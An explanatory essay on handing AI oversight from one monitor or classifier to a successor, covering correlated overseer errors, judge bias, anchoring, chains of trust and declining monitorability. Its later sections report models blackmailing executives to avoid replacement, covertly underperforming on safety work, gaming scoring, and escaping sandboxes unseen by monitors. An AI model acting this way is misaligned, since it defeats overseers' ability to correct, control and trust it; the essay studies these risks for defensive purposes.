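If two overseers err independently, the chance that both miss a harmful action is the product of their miss rates. If each misses 10% of harmful actions, together they would miss 1%.

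Overseers are unlikely to err independently. Two overseers have correlated errors if they miss the same cases more often than chance would predict. A correlation *ρ* of 0 means their misses are unrelated, and with equal miss rates a correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same cases. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂,

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

At a correlation of 0.4, which is typical of the AI judges discussed below, the two overseers in the example would together miss 4.6% of harmful actions. The second overseer would add 5.4 percentage points of coverage instead of 9.

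Two overseers that each catch 70% of harmful actions might together catch 91% if they err independently, only 70% if they miss the same cases, or 100% if they never miss the same one. The operator can't tell which from their separate catch rates, and has to run both on the same harmful cases and count how many at least one of them catches. Drugs are more predictable, because when two compete for one receptor and neither changes how fast the body clears the other, their doses determine their combined occupancy.

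### Three rules for combining verdicts

An operator with two overseers can let either one block an action, require both to agree to block it, or let one decide while the other only advises. The table shows how these rules perform when each overseer catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Coverage, independent errors | Coverage, correlation 0.4 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.4 |
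|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can block | 99% | 95.4% | 1.99% | 1.6% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 84.6% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| One decides | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% |

If the two overseers' errors are correlated, the pair behaves more like a single overseer under both rules. If either overseer can block, the pair catches less than it would with independent errors, but it also raises fewer false alarms because some of them coincide.

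If both overseers must object before an action is blocked, they catch less together than either would alone, so requiring agreement is a poor rule for a handover meant to protect coverage. It can still be useful elsewhere. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar rule. It blocks an action only if both stages object, so its second stage removed most of the false alarms but added misses.

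Because harmful actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each harmful action caught. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, and each overseer catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. One overseer would catch nine harmful actions and raise 40 false alarms. If the overseers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, a second overseer with the power to block would catch about half an action more on average and add 24 false alarms, or roughly 44 for each additional harmful action stopped. That may be worthwhile if the harmful action would have deleted a production database.

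An operator willing to accept the false alarms that a pair of overseers raises could instead make a single overseer stricter. A fair test therefore compares the pair with one overseer adjusted to raise as many false alarms.

### When a classifier replaced people

Anthropic's study of auto mode is the most detailed public comparison of an outgoing and an incoming overseer. The outgoing overseers were people, and the incoming one was a classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

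Anthropic published five of the numbers in this table (937, 143, 800, 6 and the total of 1,053), and the other four follow from them:

| | People blocked | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the people or the classifier could have blocked a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Keeping the people would have added about half a percentage point of coverage and required someone to answer every prompt.

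People added little mainly because they caught so little, but also because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They blocked 13.6% of all the commands. At that rate they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, but they blocked only 6. Some commands seem to have looked harmless to both. If every command was a separate case, chance would not readily explain the gap, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

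A direct switch from people to the classifier would have lost those six catches, about 4% of what the old overseers caught. That loss is small compared with the 800 new catches, unless the six were of a particularly damaging kind, which we can't tell from the published totals.

How much the people catch also depends on how tired they are. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The study gives no false-alarm rate for either, so it can't show how much work the pair would have wrongly blocked.

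Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the two groups contained different sessions, so nobody can tell from them which harms both overseers would have stopped.

### When a classifier replaced its predecessor

The retest after Apollo Research's attacks is closer to a handover between AI overseers. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, counting the attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic beforehand.

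These figures give a rough idea of what an overlap would have added. If the old classifier missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 that the old one caught, for a total of 78 misses. If either classifier could block an attack, only 60 would get through, so keeping the old one would have removed nearly a quarter of the new one's misses. If their errors were independent, though, only about nine attacks would have got past both. The implied correlation between their errors is just under 0.6.

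So the old classifier could have stopped about 23% of what the new one missed, whereas people in the other study stopped only 5% of what the classifier there missed. The people presumably differed more from their classifier than the old classifier did from the new one, but they approved nearly everything. To be useful, a second overseer has to catch a good share of the cases the first one misses, and being different from the first doesn't guarantee that. However, the two sets of cases differed, and some of the old classifier's extra catches may have been luck.

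### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, which would make the system very reliable.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

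Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The specification was clear, and students at both universities shared faults. They made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard for all of them. Two AI overseers reading the same ambiguous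 request could make the same mistake for the same reason, even if their developers had nothing in common.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They combined models from several developers with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points.

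Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that went by majority. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better ones could outvote it. Voting could not correct the mistake with the circles when two members of a group shared it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests. An overlap between overseers should likewise be good at catching mistakes that only one of them makes and poor at catching mistakes they share.

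### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

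*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from two accurate models. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If the trend has continued, each new generation of overseers may be better individually but offer less protection as a pair.

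How often two overseers agree when both are wrong is an imperfect guide if they can only block or allow, because there is only one way to miss a harmful action. The relevant question is whether they miss the same cases. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine judges from seven model families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence followed from another. On the main test, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

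A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and two are worth about 1.4. Adding more judges of the same kind would not raise the total above 2.6. The majority did no better than the best single judge on the main test and worse on two others. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct even on questions that divided them, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the judges were also worth only about two votes when the task was to choose the better of two answers.

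*SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so using different families helps but leaves most of the correlation in place. The panel was worth only 2.6 independent votes, though it outperformed every individual judge.

Asking the same model several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues found that errors in repeated votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Using five votes instead of one from the smallest Qwen3 model raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

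The benefit of a second overseer also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models chose the right answer to 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote loses a correct answer that only one model gives. Letting any overseer block an action would stop a harmful action that only one overseer caught, but it would also block a harmless action whenever one overseer objected by mistake.

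An operator may be able to find overseers that differ usefully without labelling any cases. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of responses from 38 models, much as a computer compresses files. Two responses share patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers corrected for length and the mix of characters.

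Models with less in common by this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. When five models were chosen to be different, their majority vote gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than that of equally capable panels. The gain is modest, and the tests did not include agents using tools. A developer that always replaces its overseer with its own next model also has few candidates to choose from.

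### Judges and their own families

Shared blind spots would be worse if the overseers also favoured the agent they were watching. In Codex and Claude Code, the agent and its reviewer normally come from the same developer, so the outgoing and incoming overseers could both favour that agent.

A judge that often prefers its own family's answers may be biased, or those answers may be better. To separate the two, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared how a family's answers did with a judge from that family and with judges from three others. In all four families tested, the answers did better with their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Counting only how often each judge preferred its own family's answers would have made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, when the two had about the same bias and Qwen's answers were better.

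Familiarity may explain much of this. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the estimated effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but if it does, that would explain why removing names does little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8% of the bias towards the judge's own.

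The effect isn't universal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters on answers from three model families and found no detectable favouritism in any of them. All these studies also concern the quality of answers, and a judge that slightly prefers a familiar style may still block a familiar-looking command that deletes a database.

Kim and colleagues describe a more direct danger. When a model judged other models' answers without an answer key, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. An overseer that misreads "clean up" as permission to delete would likewise approve a deletion by an agent that misread the phrase the same way. If the overseer's successor misread it too, both would approve the deletion during the overlap.

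### What a successor might inherit

A developer can make the correlation worse by training the new overseer on the old one's verdicts. Every harmful action the old overseer approved is then labeled harmless in the training data, so agreement between the two would be very weak evidence that either was right.

Traits might also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model instructed to love cats produced only lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists sometimes came to name the cat as its favourite animal. If an overseer's leniency could spread like this, a developer could not remove it by filtering out the bad verdicts.

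Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In the openly available models they studied, it appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the task. With one setting, students trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named the wolf 50% of the time when given that instruction, but only 13% of the time without it, close to the 9% of an untrained model.

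Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's own service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so the LoRA explanation hasn't been tested there. In a handover, ordinary copying of the predecessor's wrong verdicts is the more likely problem, which a developer can avoid by training the successor on cases that people have labelled.

### Hiding the earlier verdict

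Two overseers that make quite different errors still stop being independent if one sees what the other decided. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge saw only the text and the rubric. In another, it also saw a note that described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

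Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw the note with an earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and the share of texts that passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. The note also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole drop. Every earlier score was failing, so the experiment didn't test whether a high score would make the judges more lenient, which is the greater worry for an overseer.

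A second experiment is closer to a handover. An older classifier had sorted 441 business messages by whether they broke the rules, and it got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again. It corrected 48 of those errors when it didn't see the old labels and only 25 when it did. The researchers also attached false labels to messages the old classifier had got right. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 judged correctly without a label, it switched to the false label on 17, or about 10%.

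Kapetanovic and colleagues tried telling the judge to ignore the earlier verdict. This instruction prevented the average loss of accuracy in the experiment with false labels, but when they tested it on one of the 20 texts, it didn't reduce the drop in scores. Asking the judge to reason step by step made that drop larger.

The incoming overseer should therefore not see the outgoing one's verdict. A second overseer is meant to catch what the first one missed, and in the experiment with business messages, seeing the first verdict roughly halved the number of corrections. Traces of a verdict can also survive in the record of the agent's work. If the old overseer denies a request and the agent writes that it will try another way because the reviewer refused, a successor that reads the agent's messages will learn of the refusal. The operator would have to give both overseers the record as it stood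 before either had ruled, and remove references to earlier rulings where possible. Once both verdicts are in, a person or a third model can compare them and settle any disagreement.

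## Can an older overseer vouch for a more capable successor?

When two overseers disagree, the operator needs some way to tell which is right. A doctor switching a patient from one drug to another judges both by how the patient is doing, but an operator replacing an overseer often has no equivalent measure. The old model's verdicts may be the closest thing to a standard, yet the operator wants the new model because it should detect problems the old one misses. If the new model blocks an action the old one would have approved, it may have made a mistake or caught a problem the old one missed. If both approve an action, it may be harmless, or its harm may be too subtle for either model to detect.

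Agreement with the old overseer is a poor test of a more capable successor. Suppose the old overseer judges 80% of a set of hard cases correctly. A perfect successor would agree with it 80% of the time, and an exact copy would agree 100% of the time. An operator who chose the candidate that agreed most often would pick the copy and reject the perfect successor.

The outcome sometimes shows whether an overseer's decision was right. If an approved command wipes a database, the approval was wrong. But a blocked command has no consequences, so the operator sees outcomes only for approvals. The operator could run blocked commands in a disposable copy of the system to see what they would have done. That would reveal a deletion, but probably not a change to a program that causes trouble months later.

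The older overseer can also check some of the successor's work, because confirming a problem is often easier than finding it. If the successor blocks a script, it can cite the line that deletes the backups, and the older overseer can confirm what that line does even if it would never have noticed it. Any problems the successor misses are among its approvals, which give the older overseer nothing similar to confirm. The older overseer can therefore vouch fairly well for its successor's blocks but poorly for its approvals.

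### Passing trust along a chain

Some safety researchers hope to get around this problem by keeping each increase in capability small. People can't directly evaluate a system far more capable than they are, but they may be able to evaluate one only slightly more capable. That system could evaluate the next one, and so on.

The chain starts with a model that people have tested thoroughly and whose behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour in use. This model tests a somewhat more capable successor on somewhat harder work. Because the gap is small, it mainly has to rule out that the successor behaves well only while being tested. If the successor passes, it takes over and tests the model after it. Supporters compare the process to a ball in a bowl. A sound model would notice and repair minor damage, just as the ball rolls back to the centre after a small push, but a hard push sends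 the ball over the rim. Supporters claim only that the chain could be at least as safe as leaving people in charge of work they can no longer follow, not that it would be safe in absolute terms.

Critics object that a chain of overseers can't make up for what was missing at the start. If the people grading the first model reward reassuring answers, the model will learn to reassure and may then approve successors that do the same. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares this to the telephone game, in which "check your work carefully" could turn into "make your work look carefully checked". Supporters answer that models can learn most of their abilities on tasks with checkable answers, and that people can judge how a model responds to new evidence without knowing the right conclusion. This is a reasonable answer for some skills, but it assumes that good conduct on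 checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, which is the point in dispute.

A second dispute is over what developers should do when a test catches a bad successor. If they train the model until it passes, they may only teach it to hide the fault from that test. Supporters would rather discard the model and train another by a different method. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 10 are sound, 85 have a fault that the test detects and 5 have one that it misses. Discarding every candidate that fails leaves 15, a third of them bad. If developers instead trained the 85 until they passed, and this cured half and taught the other half to hide the fault, all 100 would pass and nearly half would be bad. Discarding works better in this example, but it still lets through every fault the test can't detect.

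An honest overseer also needs to be competent in the domain it oversees. An honest bookkeeper put in charge of a hospital could do great harm, and an overseer that is reliable on software agents might be unable to judge agents that run a laboratory. Some proposals would have many copies of the weaker model check the stronger one together, which works if the job divides into parts that can be checked separately. But ten readers with one chapter each could easily miss a contradiction between the second chapter and the ninth.

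In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had models play four games in which one side oversees the other, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher scores about 91% of the available points. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debates, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates were lower when the systems under oversight were stronger. Games are a rough stand-in for reviewing an agent's commands, but the results suggest that success depends heavily on the task.

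Engels and colleagues also calculated the best number of steps, since more steps don't always help. If one large step succeeds 50% of the time and two half-steps succeed 75% of the time each, both half-steps succeed 56% of the time. With four quarter-steps at 85% each, all four succeed only 52% of the time. The risk of failure compounds in the same way under the ball-in-a-bowl argument unless later models repair earlier failures.

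It also assumes that each model makes a real effort at its share of the checking. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that one leading model did not. There is also no agreed test of whether a model is ready for the role. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently.

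### How small losses add up

Coverage can leak away even if every model in the chain is honest. Suppose every handover lost 2% of what remained of the first overseer's catches, about the loss in Anthropic's retest of its classifier. If no later model regained any of it, the share left after *n* handovers would be

share left = 0.98ⁿ

That comes to 90% after five handovers, 82% after ten and 67% after twenty. With a new model every six months, ten handovers would take five years. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would not show the total decline.

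In practice, successors would probably regain some of these cases. If each one regained half of everything lost so far, much as Anthropic's new classifier did with the old one's misses, the share retained would settle at about 96%. But even with an average of 96%, one rare kind of attack could be lost completely, especially one that developers have stopped thinking about.

The remedy is for the operator to keep a permanent archive of every harmful action that any overseer or person has caught, and to test each new candidate on all of them. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 cases and the first successor misses 20. The operator can see which 20 it missed and retrain the model, add a fixed rule or keep the old overseer for cases of that kind. The next candidate is then tested on all 1,000 again, including those 20. Losses can still occur, but they can't accumulate unnoticed, because each candidate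 is measured against the full archive rather than against its predecessor.

Running 1,000 cases costs little, but keeping them usable is harder because a candidate must receive everything the original overseer saw, including the agent's earlier steps, the files and the policy in force. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, recommends preserving old models, the software that tested them and samples of their work. It warns that agents' web searches are difficult to reproduce because pages change. Developers must also avoid training on the whole archive, so the operator should withhold part of it from them.

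An archive can't reveal harm that nobody caught at the time. To find such harm, EleutherAI proposes the reverse procedure, in which developers retest old models with new audits. Suppose a model's original audits found misbehaviour in 2% of its tasks, and later audits found 3%, 3.8%, 4% and 4% again. If the figure stays at 4%, the original audits probably caught about half of the misbehaviour. The result arrives late, but developers can use it to estimate how much current audits may be missing.

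EleutherAI found a first sign of this pattern in Anthropic's published scores, where the same models tended to look more misaligned under each newer audit. But Anthropic changed the judge models along with the audits, and a change of judge alone can shift scores a lot, so some of the rise may reflect stricter marking.

### What a weak supervisor can teach a stronger model

An older model that can't fully check its successor may still be able to train it. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes the experiment that started this line of research. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019. GPT-4 could have learned to copy the weaker model's mistakes, so the researchers used a method that encouraged it to disagree when it was confident. GPT-4 then typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks,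 well above the weaker model.

The method did not work on ChatGPT preference data, which records which of two answers people prefer. Predicting such preferences is a judge's job, so this failure matters more than the successes for a handover between overseers. OpenAI also cautioned that future models may imitate their supervisors' errors more easily. It did get promising early results when it went from a small model to a large one through intermediate models, as a chain of handovers would.

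*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the stronger model already has rather than teaching it anything new. If that is right, an old overseer could show its successor what kind of thing to look for, and the successor could then recognise examples the old one would miss. But the old overseer could not correct a successor whose own knowledge was wrong.

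Researchers usually measure success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on true answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 80% and the strong model trained on true answers 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (April 2026) reports that two people spent seven days on four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. Claude agents then spent five more days on the problem and recovered 97%, for about $18,000.

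Claude's gains on the alignment task vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic adds in a technical post that the agents gamed the scoring in ways its researchers had not anticipated, and that the bottleneck is now designing tests that agents can optimise for without overfitting. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points to a similar weakness in reward models, which score answers for training. Their gains on familiar preferences can fail to carry over when the preferences shift. This matters for an overseer because the cases it judges shift whenever the agents change.

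*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the strong model decide when it needs the weak model's labels. This may produce a better strong model, but in a handover it would let the successor choose when its predecessor could correct it. The models in the study differed only in size, and the paper acknowledges that strong models may deceive weak supervisors.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew that the student had surpassed its teacher because they had correct answers that the teacher never saw. A real handover lacks this advantage, and the weaker model could not have certified the student on its own.

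### Is the job getting harder?

A successor also has to oversee newer agents than its predecessor did. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines how well present oversight methods will keep working. The report, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. It concludes that oversight works reasonably well today but depends on properties that models happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game tests.

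The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate, such as models storing their memories in a form people can't read. Simple tools for reading a model's internal activity are coming into use, but the more advanced ones are not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. These are expert judgements about the future, and the experts disagreed on several points, including whether watching a model's actions alone would be enough to prevent harm. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties.

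By December, AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

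AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs where it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend toward more undetected escapes will reverse by itself.

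The likely cause of this trend is models' ability to reason without writing, which OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. *Monitoring monitorability*, an earlier study by OpenAI researchers, found that agents tend to be easier to monitor when they write longer reasoning. The same problem affects overseers, since a successor that can work through a hard case without writing may leave its predecessor no reasoning to check.

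EleutherAI has tried to model the race between oversight and evasion. In its model, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Some of that work is uncooperative, meaning that it tends to make later systems harder to oversee and correct. Cooperative work produces some uncooperative work by accident, and both kinds reproduce themselves. Developers can fix only the misbehaviour they observe:

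observed share = monitoring / (monitoring + evasion)

Here "monitoring" means all the methods developed so far to detect misbehaviour, and "evasion" means everything that defeats them, including the growing complexity of the systems. If the two are equal, developers see half of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI estimates that developers now observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of AI work and that it actually occurs in about 5%.

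On the central estimates, the uncooperative share rises to about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. About 35% of the simulated futures ended well. Roughly tripling the monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast, would keep the share below 10% on the central estimates.

The 25% figure is unreliable. EleutherAI assumes a two-to-one advantage for evasion without strong reasons for that number, and it also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour is the kind that spreads to successors. If only a tenth of it is, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%.

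In the simulations, a good record did not prove that a path would end well. For every path that did, there was one that ended badly even though its observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's. The record was still informative. The chance of a good outcome rose from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI contributed as much to AI development as people did, and fell to 29% if it was higher. No single handover decided the outcome, so an operator would have reason to keep testing a successor long after it had taken over.

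### What can stand outside the chain

Cases with known answers are the simplest independent reference. They are expensive to label, and the hardest cases tend to be missing because nobody could label them. They also leave little room to show improvement. If the old overseer already catches 98% of the harmful cases in the set, even a perfect successor can score at most two points higher. Adding cases from real incidents, whose answers became clear only afterwards, would make the set harder.

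Testers can also plant harmful actions in an agent's work and see whether the overseer blocks them. The testers know which actions are harmful because they wrote them. Hiding a fault also takes less skill than finding one, so a person, or even the old overseer, could write cases that are difficult for the successor. This method requires skilled labour and safeguards that stop the action if the overseer lets it through. It covers only harm that testers can imagine, and the overseer may recognise the test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether planted temptations, which test a model's own conduct, provide any meaningful evidence.

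People can also compare the overseers by judging real actions on which the two disagree. Suppose both overseers review 10,000 actions. The new one alone blocks 60, and the old one alone blocks 40. People examine all 100 without knowing which overseer objected, and find that 12 of the 60 and 5 of the 40 were harmful. Switching to the new overseer alone would stop the 12 harmful actions that the old one missed but let through the 5 that only the old one blocked. Letting either overseer block an action would stop all 17. But if both overseers approved 9,800 actions and one in a thousand of those was harmful, about ten more harmful actions would have escaped both. People would have to read roughly 1,000 of the approved actions to find one of them.

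People also misjudge what agents do, as Anthropic's study of auto mode showed. Adjudicators with more time and a narrower question should do better, but an operator ought to have two of them judge some cases separately and measure how often they disagree. UK AISI combined human judgement with automation when it built a monitor to find models cheating in its evaluations. Staff checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. The monitor could still miss some cheating, so UK AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

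Outside bodies have no stake in declaring a new model ready. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of the model. Supply-chain attacks reach a target through software or services it depends on. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The test examined the model as an agent, not as an overseer, but it shows that a successor can be worse than its predecessors in a way that general capability scores would not reveal.

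Such tests take time before a release, and they depend on access that the developer controls. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the share of runs that go uncaught for different pairs of agent and monitor. This is close to what an operator would want to know when choosing a new overseer. But at OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's monitors on the GPT-5 transcripts with visible reasoning, so it could not test whether another company's monitor would have caught more.

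## Could the models behave differently because of the handover?

A drug works the same way whether or not the doctor plans to stop it, but an AI overseer might behave differently if it is told about the handover or infers it from what it reads. An outgoing overseer could try to prevent its replacement or skew its own verdicts. An incoming one could judge more carefully while on trial than afterwards. Either could also be lenient when assessing the other. Researchers have tested something close to each of these possibilities, but mostly in invented scenarios, and apparently never during a real change of overseer.

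### When a model learns of its replacement

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in the role of "Alex", an AI that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and install a newer system. The researchers counted how often the model resorted to blackmail.

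In one version, the model had instructions to serve American interests, and its replacement would have the opposite goals. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described the new system as having the same priorities and better performance. The second version is much closer to a routine upgrade. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, successor with opposite goals | Blackmail, successor with the same goals |
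|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even without a conflict of goals, whereas GPT-4.1 did so only if its successor would pursue different goals. Some models reasoned that they couldn't verify what they were told about the successor's goals, so an operator can't count on reassurance to prevent blackmail.

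Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models almost no alternative to misbehaving. In the blackmail scenario, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and his superiors could not be reached. The researchers had also revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They acknowledge that placing the affair and the shutdown so close together may have prompted the models to connect them. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Still, explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage only reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

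Newer Claude models do much better on the same test. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models have stopped blackmailing in testing, beginning with Haiku 4.5. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training behind this. Training Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and improved behaviour more on a broader assessment.

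A score of zero is less informative for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. An operator who wants to know how an overseer would react to being replaced therefore needs to test it on scenarios that its developer hasn't used for training.

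Anthropic has also tried to make retirement less final. The Slop, a news site, reports that Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it will try to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it no longer offers. In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording their preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. Its reasons included the risk that models would act to avoid shutdown, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have welfare that matters morally.

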